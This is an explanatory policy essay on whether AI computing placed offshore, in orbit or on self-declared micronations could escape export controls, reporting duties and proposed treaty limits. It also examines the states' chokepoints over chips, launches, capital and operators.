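# Whether Compute Beyond National Jurisdiction Could Undermine AI Compute Governance

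## What compute governance controls, and where national jurisdiction ends

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling, tracking or reporting the hardware and computation it uses. Compute means processing capacity for AI and the specialised chips that supply it. Governments have adopted this approach because datasets and algorithms, which anyone can copy, are harder to police than a large stock of chips, which is expensive, bulky and uses a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as detectable, because training needs physical facilities that draw a great deal of power; excludable, because a government can withhold advanced chips; and quantifiable, because the size of a training run, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is a rough proxy for what the model can do.

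Compute governance depends on some government having authority over the seller of the chips, the owner of the data center, or the company that trains the model. Several companies now want to put data centers where no state has territorial sovereignty. Starcloud, a startup backed by the chip designer Nvidia, launched the first satellite data center in late 2025, and SpaceX intends to offer the same service, according to Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026). The advantages the law firm lists are commercial (plentiful sunlight, easier cooling, no land to acquire). Some people nevertheless hope, and others fear, that computing in orbit, at sea or on a self-declared micronation would escape the controls. Whether it could do so depends on what the controls apply to and who has authority in those places.

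### Export controls, reporting duties and proposed treaty limits

Export controls apply to chips, and the United States has used them to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the restrictions, sorts buyers by destination and ownership. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters in early November 2026 needed a licence for any shipment to about 40 listed countries. They also needed one to ship anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

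That left a gap, since a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a third country without taking delivery of any. BIS tried to close it with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, "wherever located", that gives companies from those countries access to a significant volume of computing power. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 TPP, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard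 USA, 2026) repeats the same figure from TechCrunch.

The control also applies after chips are sold. If a foreign data center later takes on such a customer, its owner or operator must get an authorisation for chips already installed there, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content does not apply, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

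The rule may not have a firm legal basis. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had pressed for a new statute to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. Congress may still grant that power. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push to write chip controls into the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. However, the Commerce Department can also license exports on a large scale. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

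For a data center at sea or in orbit, the words "wherever located" matter most. Read plainly, they cover a barge as well as a warehouse in Malaysia. But the requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and which the US government never enforced. A company from an unlisted country that put chips on a ship registered in another unlisted country would therefore seem to need no licence under either test. The US government can change that quickly by listing more countries or naming the company. Lau and colleagues record that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six others to its Entity List of foreign firms subject to special licensing. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data center company that faced allegations of helping restricted chips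 reach China.

Reporting duties apply to the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act includes the second condition because developers plan training on this scale and allocate the compute in advance, as the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so they know before a run ends whether it will meet the threshold. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

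A US executive order of October 2023 required federal reports from developers above a compute threshold, and on clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second over fast internal networks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have since passed their own laws. California's, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more, according to a Center for Data Innovation comparison that also covers the New York and Illinois laws. Developers in California must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days but within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger,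 according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with the same 10^26 threshold, is pending in the House.

The European duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever its chips are, so a company that sells to Europeans cannot avoid it by training offshore. A company that sells nothing in the EU has no such duty, whether its chips are in the US or in orbit. The main weakness is verification. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report, or of confirming that they have disclosed every run.

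A limit on training itself exists only as a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could check that no training run exceeds "some agreed-upon threshold", without specifying the number. Inspectors would first locate the world's AI chips, then set aside facilities too small for a large run, and then confirm that the remaining ones are doing other work. The second step is difficult because developers can spread a single run over many sites. A cheating party might combine data centers of about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch sites of that size or smaller. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret facilities. They worry most about a well-resourced state with undeclared compute, meaning AI hardware hidden from an authority entitled to know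 of it.

A treaty binds states, and reaches a company only through a state that has authority over it. Identifying that state takes some care at sea and in space.

### The legal map

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) divides the oceans into zones, and the Outer Space Treaty (1967) governs orbit. The United States has not joined the Convention but accepts its zones as customary law.

| Place | Extent | Who has authority |
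|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast | The coastal state, as sovereign over water, seabed and airspace |
| Exclusive economic zone | From there up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | The coastal state over resources, energy from wind and water, artificial islands and platforms; the flag state over ships |
| High seas | Waters beyond every exclusive economic zone | The flag state over each ship; no state over the water |
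| Deep seabed | Sea floor beyond every state's continental shelf | The International Seabed Authority over mining; no state as sovereign |
| Orbit | Above national airspace; no treaty fixes where it begins | The state of registry over each object; no state over the orbit itself |

A fixed platform full of servers 100 nautical miles offshore thus needs the coastal state's permission. So does an underwater data center (servers in sealed vessels on the seabed, cooled by seawater and usually cabled to shore) if it is within 12 nautical miles of shore, as it would be with a short cable. Ships are harder to classify because foreign ships may sail freely through an exclusive economic zone, and the Convention does not define when a vessel moored for years with a data center in its hold becomes an installation. A coastal state that objected to the operation would presumably argue that the vessel had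 become one.

On the high seas a ship is, with few exceptions, subject only to the jurisdiction of its flag state, the state that registers it. Owners can choose that state. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands all register ships for foreign owners, and an operator could look for the state with the least oversight of computing. Operating without a flag is worse for the operator, since the warships of any state may stop and board a vessel that has no nationality. Building an island does not help much either, because under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own, and no state may claim any part of the high seas. A state can also regulate its own nationals wherever they are, so a US export rule can bind a US company that sells to a barge operator on the high seas.

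Space law makes states responsible for more of what private companies do than the law of the sea does. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite's state of registry, the state that has entered it on its national register, keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for what private companies do in space, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A flag state's duties mostly concern a ship's safety, crew and papers, and it has no such general responsibility for the business its ships carry on. An orbital data center (one or more satellites that carry AI chips and run on their own solar panels) should therefore always have a government responsible for it.

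The treaty does not specify which state is the appropriate one, and a multinational venture may have several candidates. Foley Hoag treats the launching state as the minimum. That term includes the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used for it, so one satellite can have several launching states. Foley Hoag gives the example of the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from US providers whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. An operator that launches from US territory therefore cannot put its customers' files beyond a US warrant by storing them in orbit. Foley Hoag also suggests that a state could attract investors by pressing legal claims on behalf of the operators it hosts, as flag states do for ships. A state could similarly attract operators through lax supervision, and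 Article VI would make it responsible for them without guaranteeing that it supervised them well.

### A reference cluster

How much any of this matters depends on how many chips are involved. Take as a standard case a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, that is, any set of AI chips with the combined processing power of 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster draws 150 to 200 megawatts once servers, networking and cooling are included. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and that training makes use of 35% of that peak. Then

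100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The table gives the time to reach three totals, with the same assumptions applied to the 5,000-chip site that worries Scher and Thiergart and to the 750 chips of the US remote-access rule.

| Training run | 100,000 chips | 5,000 chips | 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3.3 days | 66 days | 1.2 years |
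| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 33 days | 1.8 years | 12 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025) | 165 days | 9 years | 60 years |

At half the utilisation, every entry doubles, but the reference cluster still passes the EU threshold well within the two weeks that the AI Act allows for notification. Its theoretical peak is 10^20 operations per second, exactly the level at which the 2023 US order would have required a report. The 750-chip limit is less than a hundredth of the cluster, and 750 chips could not finish a run of record size in any useful time. BIS set the limit low enough to cover much smaller projects, and to cover running finished models (inference) as well as training them.

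The reference cluster is smaller than the largest AI data centers of late 2026, which draw about a gigawatt, roughly five to seven times as much power. The gap in computing power is probably wider, because newer chips do more work per watt. Developers have probably also passed 5 × 10^26 FLOP since the estimate of September 2025. The reference cluster could still repeat the largest known run of 2025 in under six months. Such a run would count as frontier training (training at or near the largest scale of the time) by the standard of a year earlier.

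Companies and states could try to escape compute governance in several ways. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s on a Liberian-flagged barge is trying to avoid a US licence requirement, but the requirement still applies to the chips at sea. A developer that trains a 10^26 FLOP model in orbit and sells it in Paris must still notify the European Commission. A state that had accepted a treaty limit and hid a few thousand chips on the seabed would be trying to gain time before inspectors noticed. The hardest case for compute governance is a company or state that wants none of these markets and accepts none of these limits. The question is whether it could assemble something like the reference cluster in a place with no territorial sovereign and run it for the 165 days of a record training run, when governments that wanted to stop it had nothing left to withhold.

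## The view that computing can move out of reach of the state

Some people think a data center can avoid government control by leaving national territory. One camp welcomes this prospect and grew out of seasteading, the idea of building permanent, self-governing settlements on the high seas. Patri Friedman, a Google engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, founded the Seasteading Institute with the investor Peter Thiel in 2008 (Ranganathan 2019, *Seasteads, land-grabs and international law*). The institute never produced a working seastead, but its case for the legal advantages of the sea also applies to servers. In 2023 an organization called Del Complex advertised barges full of AI chips on similar grounds.

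The other camp, mostly lawyers and policy analysts writing in 2026, fears that computing could move out of the state's reach. SpaceX was then seeking permission for a million satellites to carry AI chips, and US regulators approved the plan in November, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*. Vishal Sharma, a specialist in data privacy, warns in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) of "Legal Ghost Ships", processors in orbit that no democratic audit or subpoena can reach. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worry that the skies could become "a tax haven for data". A panelist at a space business conference at the University of Alabama in Huntsville gave aerospace companies a similar warning in National Law Review's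 *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026).

### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the fact that governments wrote their rules for buildings on their own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes compute governance as a tool for states that host AI compute within their borders. Zoning, grid connection and environmental review all need a fixed site, which a satellite circling the Earth every 90 to 120 minutes does not have. The Mondaq note extends the point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies according to where the person is, where the company is established and where the processing happens. On this view, location has always served as a proxy for authority, and "Space removes that proxy entirely."

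A satellite does not come under a country's law by passing over it, because no state is sovereign in orbit. The answers to two of the GDPR's three questions also do not depend on where the server is.

Inspection is a more serious difficulty. Auditors can enter a data center on land, examine the machines and check that the operator has deleted the data it should have. For one in orbit, they would have to rely on remote analysis and the operator's word, as the Mondaq note points out. Sharma adds in JURIST that no court can seize an orbiting server, and reports that several unnamed regulators privately admit they cannot inspect one. This matters beyond privacy because the treaty verification that Scher and Thiergart propose depends partly on inspectors visiting large sites.

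However, Sharma overstates the consequences. He calls orbital systems immune to the "kill-switches" of sovereign states, yet he accepts that the United States would keep jurisdiction and control over a SpaceX satellite. An American court could not physically seize the server, but it could order SpaceX, which has its offices and staff in the United States, to hand over data or switch the server off. His worry is better founded for other governments. India, for example, could not count on the United States to enforce Indian privacy law against SpaceX, since no treaty obliges the launching state to do so.

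Seasteaders add that an operator at sea can choose its government, since a shipowner may pick any flag state that will accept the ship and can change it every year. In a 2026 interview with Becker in *Building Atlantis*, Friedman calls this a competitive market in sovereignty, which land does not offer because moving between countries is so costly. He names Liberia and Panama as the most permissive flag states: "If you don't make a big stink, they don't care." An operator in orbit could look for a lenient state of registry in the same way. The Mondaq note describes a hypothetical satellite launched from one country, registered in another and operated from a third, but it raises the case out of concern about liability for an accident and does not suggest that the operator was seeking a weak regulator.

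Friedman supplies the main objection to his own argument, which is cost. He now invests in charter cities, self-governing districts that a host state agrees to, because the ocean was too expensive. His example is The World, a cruise ship of private apartments whose yearly running costs were about a sixth of its purchase price. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent cost of that size has a present value of

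(1/6) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 3.3 times the purchase price.

The example is better evidence about homes than about servers, since the chips on a barge would cost far more than the hull. But when Becker asked about keeping a company's assets at sea without people, Friedman answered that it was still more expensive, "so there has to be a reason". For AI training he favours East Africa's cheap geothermal power, which is on land and under a government.

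Opposition to data centers on land may provide the reason to move computing beyond national jurisdiction. In 2025 local campaigns blocked or stalled 48 US data center projects worth $156 billion, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch cited in Tsui and Martin's *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* (2026). On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a slightly higher count of 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The one town that sided with the industry was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

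Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the other measures as bans or complete halts, but many were narrower. Several apply only to projects above 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap would still exclude the reference cluster, which draws six to eight times as much.

Karpowership, a Turkish company that makes floating power plants, plans to build floating data centers in shipyards to avoid the permitting delays of sites on land, according to Bloomberg's *Power-Barge Firm Plans Floating Data Centers to Meet AI Demand* (2025). In *Is AI's Next Frontier Underwater and in Orbit?*, Bazilian, Gilbert and Matisek (2026) list permitting, power, cooling and land among the constraints that push computing offshore and into orbit. Leicht writes in *Escape Velocity* that in space "there are no anti-datacenter protests". Tsui and Martin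 doubt that orbital data centers are feasible, but they fear that campaigns based on electricity bills and noise would lose their grounds if the data centers left.

### The BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster

Del Complex made the boldest claim that computing could escape regulation. It announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster at the end of October 2023, in the week of President Biden's executive order on AI. The cluster was to be a solar-powered barge carrying 10,000 H100s in international waters, and Del Complex said it would be a "sovereign nation state" with its own security force. Del Complex presented the barge as an answer to the executive order and the EU's AI Act.

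The barge did not exist. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* reported that Del Complex was not a real AI company. It called itself an "alternate reality corporation", sold clothing and digital collectibles, and had a website with images that looked AI-generated. Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer who promoted the project, would answer questions only in character. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* found that the pictures of the barge were reworked photographs of a floating power plant that Siemens Energy built for the Dominican Republic.

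Data Center Dynamics reported in *Solar-powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* that Crispin objected to the word "satire" and insisted that Del Complex was a legally recognised corporation. The most concrete part of the project its reporters could find was a recruitment campaign on LinkedIn. It is fair to call the project art, since neither Crispin nor anyone else produced a hull, a chip order or a customer.

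The design would not have served its stated purpose either. Ten thousand H100s have a theoretical peak of about 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the executive order's reporting threshold for a cluster, so the same cluster would have been exempt from that duty in the United States too. At the utilisation assumed for the reference cluster, it would have needed about 330 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for a training run.

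Power was another problem. Data Center Dynamics estimated that the chips would cost $300 million and draw 100 megawatts, but the power figure seems to count 10,000 servers of eight chips each. Ten thousand single chips would draw 15 to 20 megawatts at the reference cluster's power use per chip. Even 15 megawatts would take about ten football pitches of solar panels at noon. Del Complex later added gas and steam turbines to the design, and these would need fuel deliveries.

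Many people still believed the announcement. It had over 2.2 million views, and Vice found replies that seriously criticised the plan. TechRadar's *The first AI nation?* reported it as a real project, as did Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean*, which interpreted its aim as evading US sanctions. OODA Loop's *The First $500M, 100,000 GPU AI Sovereign Territory* acknowledged that the scenario was fictional but still treated it as an indication of how organisations might avoid global regulation. Its headline gave the barge ten times as many chips as Del Complex had claimed.

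The most useful response came from the legal scholar McDonough Monroy (2023), who took the plan at face value in *Floating sovereign tech island paradises* and asked what law would govern such a barge. If it could propel itself, it would probably be a ship, subject to the jurisdiction of its flag state or, without a flag, of any country. If it were an artificial island, the state that deployed it would have jurisdiction. He rejected the claim to statehood because no country recognises even Sealand, a self-declared micronation on a platform in the North Sea. He ended by suggesting that Del Complex might do better under a government more sympathetic to its aims, which is also Friedman's argument about flags.

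The episode is evidence that technology journalists and their readers found the idea plausible, but not that anyone could carry it out. Crispin, still in character, also told Vice that regulators concentrate too much on training hardware, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". If small machines come to do what large clusters do now, compute thresholds will lose their effectiveness on land as well.

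### Which rules computing would escape

People who talk of computing escaping the state have different rules in mind, and moving the hardware does not affect them all equally.

| Kind of rule | What it applies to | Effect of moving the hardware offshore or into orbit | Who expects or advertises escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local permitting | The site | Local permits no longer apply on the high seas or in orbit, though ships and satellites need approvals of their own | Tsui and Martin, Leicht |
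| Privacy law | The company and the people whose data it holds | The law can still apply, but inspection and enforcement by foreign governments become harder | JURIST, Mondaq, LaRivee and Petit |
| Reporting duties | The developer, or the provider that puts a model on the market | Little, unless the company also leaves its home state or its market | Del Complex |
| Export controls | The chips, their seller and their user | Little, since the US rules follow the chips and the customer | Nobody directly; Tom's Hardware read Del Complex this way |
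| Treaty limits on training | The states that sign | The limit stays, but inspectors may find a site harder to reach | Nobody |

Writers who fear that computing could move out of reach of the state propose different remedies. Sharma wants international law to require satellites to carry monitoring software that proves they comply with privacy laws on Earth. LaRivee and Petit ask Congress to protect American data, and want the US government to examine foreign investment in space companies more closely, partly because Gulf investors reportedly bought more than a fifth of the shares in SpaceX's public offering. The Mondaq note recommends giving authority over a satellite to the country where its operator is incorporated and does most of its work, with certification before launch and remote technical checks afterwards.

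All of these proposals assume that some government can still give orders to the operator. They identify gaps that states have failed to fill, and do not claim that computing in orbit is permanently beyond the state. An operator could shop for a country of incorporation much as shipowners shop for a flag, which would weaken the Mondaq proposal, but that country would still have authority over the company.

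People who welcome escape from state control have also become more modest. Friedman now wants host governments to license some of their sovereignty to new cities. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* that Thiel led a $140 million investment in Panthalassa, a US startup that builds floating data centers powered by waves. The company says it is going to sea for energy, and Thiel seems less convinced than he was that seasteading will be viable soon. Panthalassa describes its floating units as self-propelled, according to Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*, so by McDonough Monroy's reasoning they would probably be ships and need a flag.

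### What the view needs for frontier training

Of those discussed above, only Del Complex describes a frontier model trained out of reach of governments. For the view to apply to such a model, three factual claims would have to be true.

For computing to move out of reach of the state, an operator would have to get the chips for the reference cluster, and spares for those that fail, even if a government objected. The commentary on the legal vacuum in orbit is mostly about data and liability, and gives little reason to believe an operator could do this.

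The cluster would also need enough power and fast connections between its chips at its location until the training run finished. Data Center Frontier thinks a group of floating units linked by satellite is better suited to inference and is an unlikely first choice for frontier training, which needs very tight networking.

Finally, the flag state or state of registry would have to keep tolerating the run, and every other state able to stop it would have to stay away or fail to find it. Friedman's remark about Liberia and Panama covered only owners who do not cause much controversy, and a record training run opposed by powerful governments would cause a lot. He also does not expect to resist states by force, since his movement is "too small and too few".

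## The view that states keep control through chips, launches and money

People who expect states to keep control start from the fact that a cluster outside national territory must still obtain chips, power and the tolerance of a government. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the origin of their argument. It set out the three properties of compute that Ansari later listed (detectable, excludable and quantifiable) and a fourth, a concentrated supply chain.

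### Four properties of governable compute

Sastry and colleagues illustrate how detectable a large cluster is with a supercomputer of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. But an owner could put the machines underground or inside a factory, and a satellite image of a data center does not show whether it runs AI.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Nobody can control access to a published algorithm in this way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

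Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but nobody has a good measure of research talent. The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. This concentration strengthens the other three properties because a government that wants to count or withhold chips has to deal with only a few companies.

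Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. They rate a finished model low on detectability and quantifiability, so the argument applies mainly to training. Once a developer has copied a model off the cluster, controlling the cluster's inputs is much less effective.

Later work makes the same argument with more emphasis on chip supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that parties to a treaty could, as a last resort, halt production of new AI chips because so few factories and equipment makers exist. Ansari warns that chipmaking may have dispersed before chips that can measure or limit their own use are widespread, since these would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

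### What a cluster still needs after it leaves

The main argument is that operators who leave a state's territory still depend on inputs from states. If an operator moves 100,000 chips to the high seas, the same companies still make the replacements and the same banks still hold the loans. Excludability and concentration are properties of the chip supply, so they do not depend on where the chips are used. Chips can also still be counted at the factory.

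How easily a data center can be detected depends on where it is. One on a ship needs no building permit or grid connection, so two of the usual traces disappear, whereas a satellite cannot be hidden, as Leicht points out. He thinks much of the data center construction of the 2030s could happen in orbit, but that compute governance will survive because the chip supply chain will.

An input is a chokepoint if so few suppliers or authorities control it that withholding it stops the activity. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the threat comes from refusal to sell rather than high prices, because most such inputs are a small share of the final product's cost and even a steep price rise barely matters. An operator with enough money to pay a high price can therefore still be stopped if suppliers refuse to sell.

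It also matters when a government or supplier can refuse an input. A one-time control works only before a cluster starts running, while a continuing control lets them cut off the input during operation. The table applies this distinction to the inputs of a cluster at sea or in orbit.

| Input | One-time or continuing control | States that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One-time at delivery; continuing for spare chips and for conditions that apply after sale | United States (design, export law), Taiwan (manufacture), Netherlands (lithography), South Korea (memory) |
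| Launch (orbit only) | One-time for each satellite, but needed again for replacements | The few states with rockets or launch sites, above all the United States |
| Radio spectrum | Continuing, if the regulator can revoke the licence | The state that licenses the satellite or ship, and states where its ground stations operate |
| Ground links | Continuing | Any state that hosts a ground station or the shore end of a cable |
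| Power | Continuing for fuel or a cable from shore; one-time for solar panels | Fuel suppliers and coastal states; China for most solar panels |
| Capital | Mostly one-time, since the operator spends it before the cluster runs | Home states of investors and banks |
| Insurance | Continuing, at each renewal | Home states of insurers |
| Staff | Continuing | States where the staff live or hold citizenship |
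| Customers | Continuing | Any state whose market the operator wants |

Chips appear under both kinds of control because US conditions continue after a sale. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds bans on military and missile uses to the limits on remote access. EU data law can follow the customer, and it might also reach an orbital data center if a member state had registered the satellite, according to the D.C. Bar's *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*

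A record training run on the reference cluster takes 165 days, and the one-time controls can have no further effect once it starts. Leicht makes the same point about orbit, where a government could not send in troops or cut off the electricity, so its practical power would move to the launches the company still needed. Some continuing controls would also be slow to take effect, since a ship could carry months of fuel and an insurance policy could outlast the run.

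Ground links are quick to cut but matter less for training than for selling a service. An operator could load the training data before departure and would then need the link mainly to send commands and retrieve the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At one gigabit per second the transfer would take

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds,

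or about four and a half hours. Leicht doubts that receiving stations give governments lasting leverage, because an owner with a backup site would recover. Inference for millions of customers needs the link all the time, so a government that closed the stations would do far more damage to that business.

The table omits local permits because compute beyond national jurisdiction does not need them, as Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) also notes for orbit. The United States licenses launches, radio spectrum and remote sensing but has no specific rules for AI data centers in orbit, according to Project DISCO, a technology policy blog. American regulators can therefore refuse an operator a launch or a frequency, but no specific rule requires them to consider how the chips will be used.

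### Authority over the operator

Governments usually regulate data centers based on their location, but they can also give orders to the company that runs the machines, since international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad (the nationality principle).

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far this principle would extend American authority. In 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries by putting one standard question to an AI search tool, and checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. For each project they looked for the operator, the company that ran the site or provided its cloud service. Computing capacity is public for few projects, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy.

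US companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of their value. Among projects described as being for AI, the share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, and companies from the host country 11%. To estimate US reach worldwide, Richardson and colleagues took the 54% of global capacity that Synergy Research Group places on US soil and added the American share of the rest:

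0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

The US government might therefore have a legal claim over about 76% of the world's compute capacity.

The figure is rough because the search was for "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured projects that governments publicise, and because Chinese data centers are underreported. The operator is also unknown for 36% of the value, partly because some projects were still being planned. If US companies turned out to run all of those projects, the worldwide figure would rise to about 93%, while better Chinese data would lower it.

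A state can also claim jurisdiction over a data center without controlling it. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments. The United States would probably have to negotiate with the country that hosts a data center before it could regulate the site through the company that runs it. There is no host country beyond national jurisdiction. A flag state might still object on behalf of a ship, but if an American company runs a satellite on the US register, the US government has authority over both the company and the satellite. Moving compute from a foreign country to orbit or the high seas could therefore strengthen US control over an American operator.

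The International Bar Association's *In orbit* adds that one operator may fall under several sets of rules, for example as a space operator, a processor of personal data and a provider of electronic communications. An operator with no home government willing to regulate it would avoid many of these rules, but it would still need the inputs in the table.

### One refusal and one willing state

A cluster cannot run if every supplier of any one essential input refuses to serve it. A single company's refusal can be enough if no one else supplies that input, but one refusal does little if there are many suppliers. For example, an operator turned away by Panama can register its ship in Liberia.

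Akimitsu scores each market on a standard index of concentration, where 10,000 means a single supplier. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 and cloud services 1,410, which is equivalent to about seven firms of equal size. But if ASML refused to sell a machine, that would affect only chips made in later years, not those already in a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten find that locating existing hardware is the hardest part of enforcement, and that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. A chip seller, cloud company or launch provider could stop a cluster soonest by refusing to supply it, because they are closest to delivery.

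A refusal also requires a supplier or government that wants to refuse. Sastry and colleagues warn that cloud companies have a profit incentive to grant too much access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a cloud provider able to enforce a state's export controls could use the same abilities to manage a shared public resource. Governments have mixed motives too. The US government promotes exports of American AI technology while restricting some of them, and Morgan Lewis reports a dispute over whether the conditions on chip sales are too weak or so strict that they prevent sales. Koopmanschap and Barten set motives aside and assess only whether enforcement is technically feasible.

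The most serious objection is that a state with its own rockets, energy, money and engineers can defeat most of the controls in the table if it wants the cluster to run. A willing state with few such inputs, such as a lenient flag state, can offer little more than registration. Among the states that might oppose US policy, China comes closest to having everything it needs. It launches its own satellites, dominates the supply of solar panels, and has its own banks and customers. Its main gap is advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues think that building a supply chain without US involvement would be extremely difficult, but they note that export controls strengthen China's incentive to try.

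Other states could supply individual inputs, such as launches. Leicht lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as well placed for launches into the orbits that suit solar-powered data centers, and suggests that companies might choose among spaceports to escape the US government. A new spaceport in one of these countries would weaken US control over launches but not over chips.

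The controls also cover less over time. Sastry and colleagues expect the compute needed for a given level of ability to keep falling, while the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising. The case for state control is therefore strongest for frontier training. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. With the assumptions used for the reference cluster, 750 H100s could do that in under four and a half days, which is too short for most continuing controls to matter.

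On this view, the states that hold scarce inputs or have authority over the operator would control a frontier run. If China helped a company train a model in orbit, the United States might be unable to stop it, but the company would still depend on China. If the United States approved an American company's run, India or Brazil could object but would have nothing essential to withhold. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes a rule that would write this imbalance into law. A satellite licensed in the United States would count as US soil for privacy and export rules, and data sovereignty laws would apply only at ground stations. Most states could then close their own ground stations or markets to the operator, but this would have little effect on a company that could finish training without them.

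## The view that orbital computing strengthens the countries that can launch

A data center in orbit needs nearly everything that one on land needs, plus a rocket to launch it, and only a few countries have large rockets. Some writers therefore expect orbital computing to give those countries, and the companies that own the rockets, more power over AI, and other governments less. They think computing would remain under state control, but that most states would have no part in that control.

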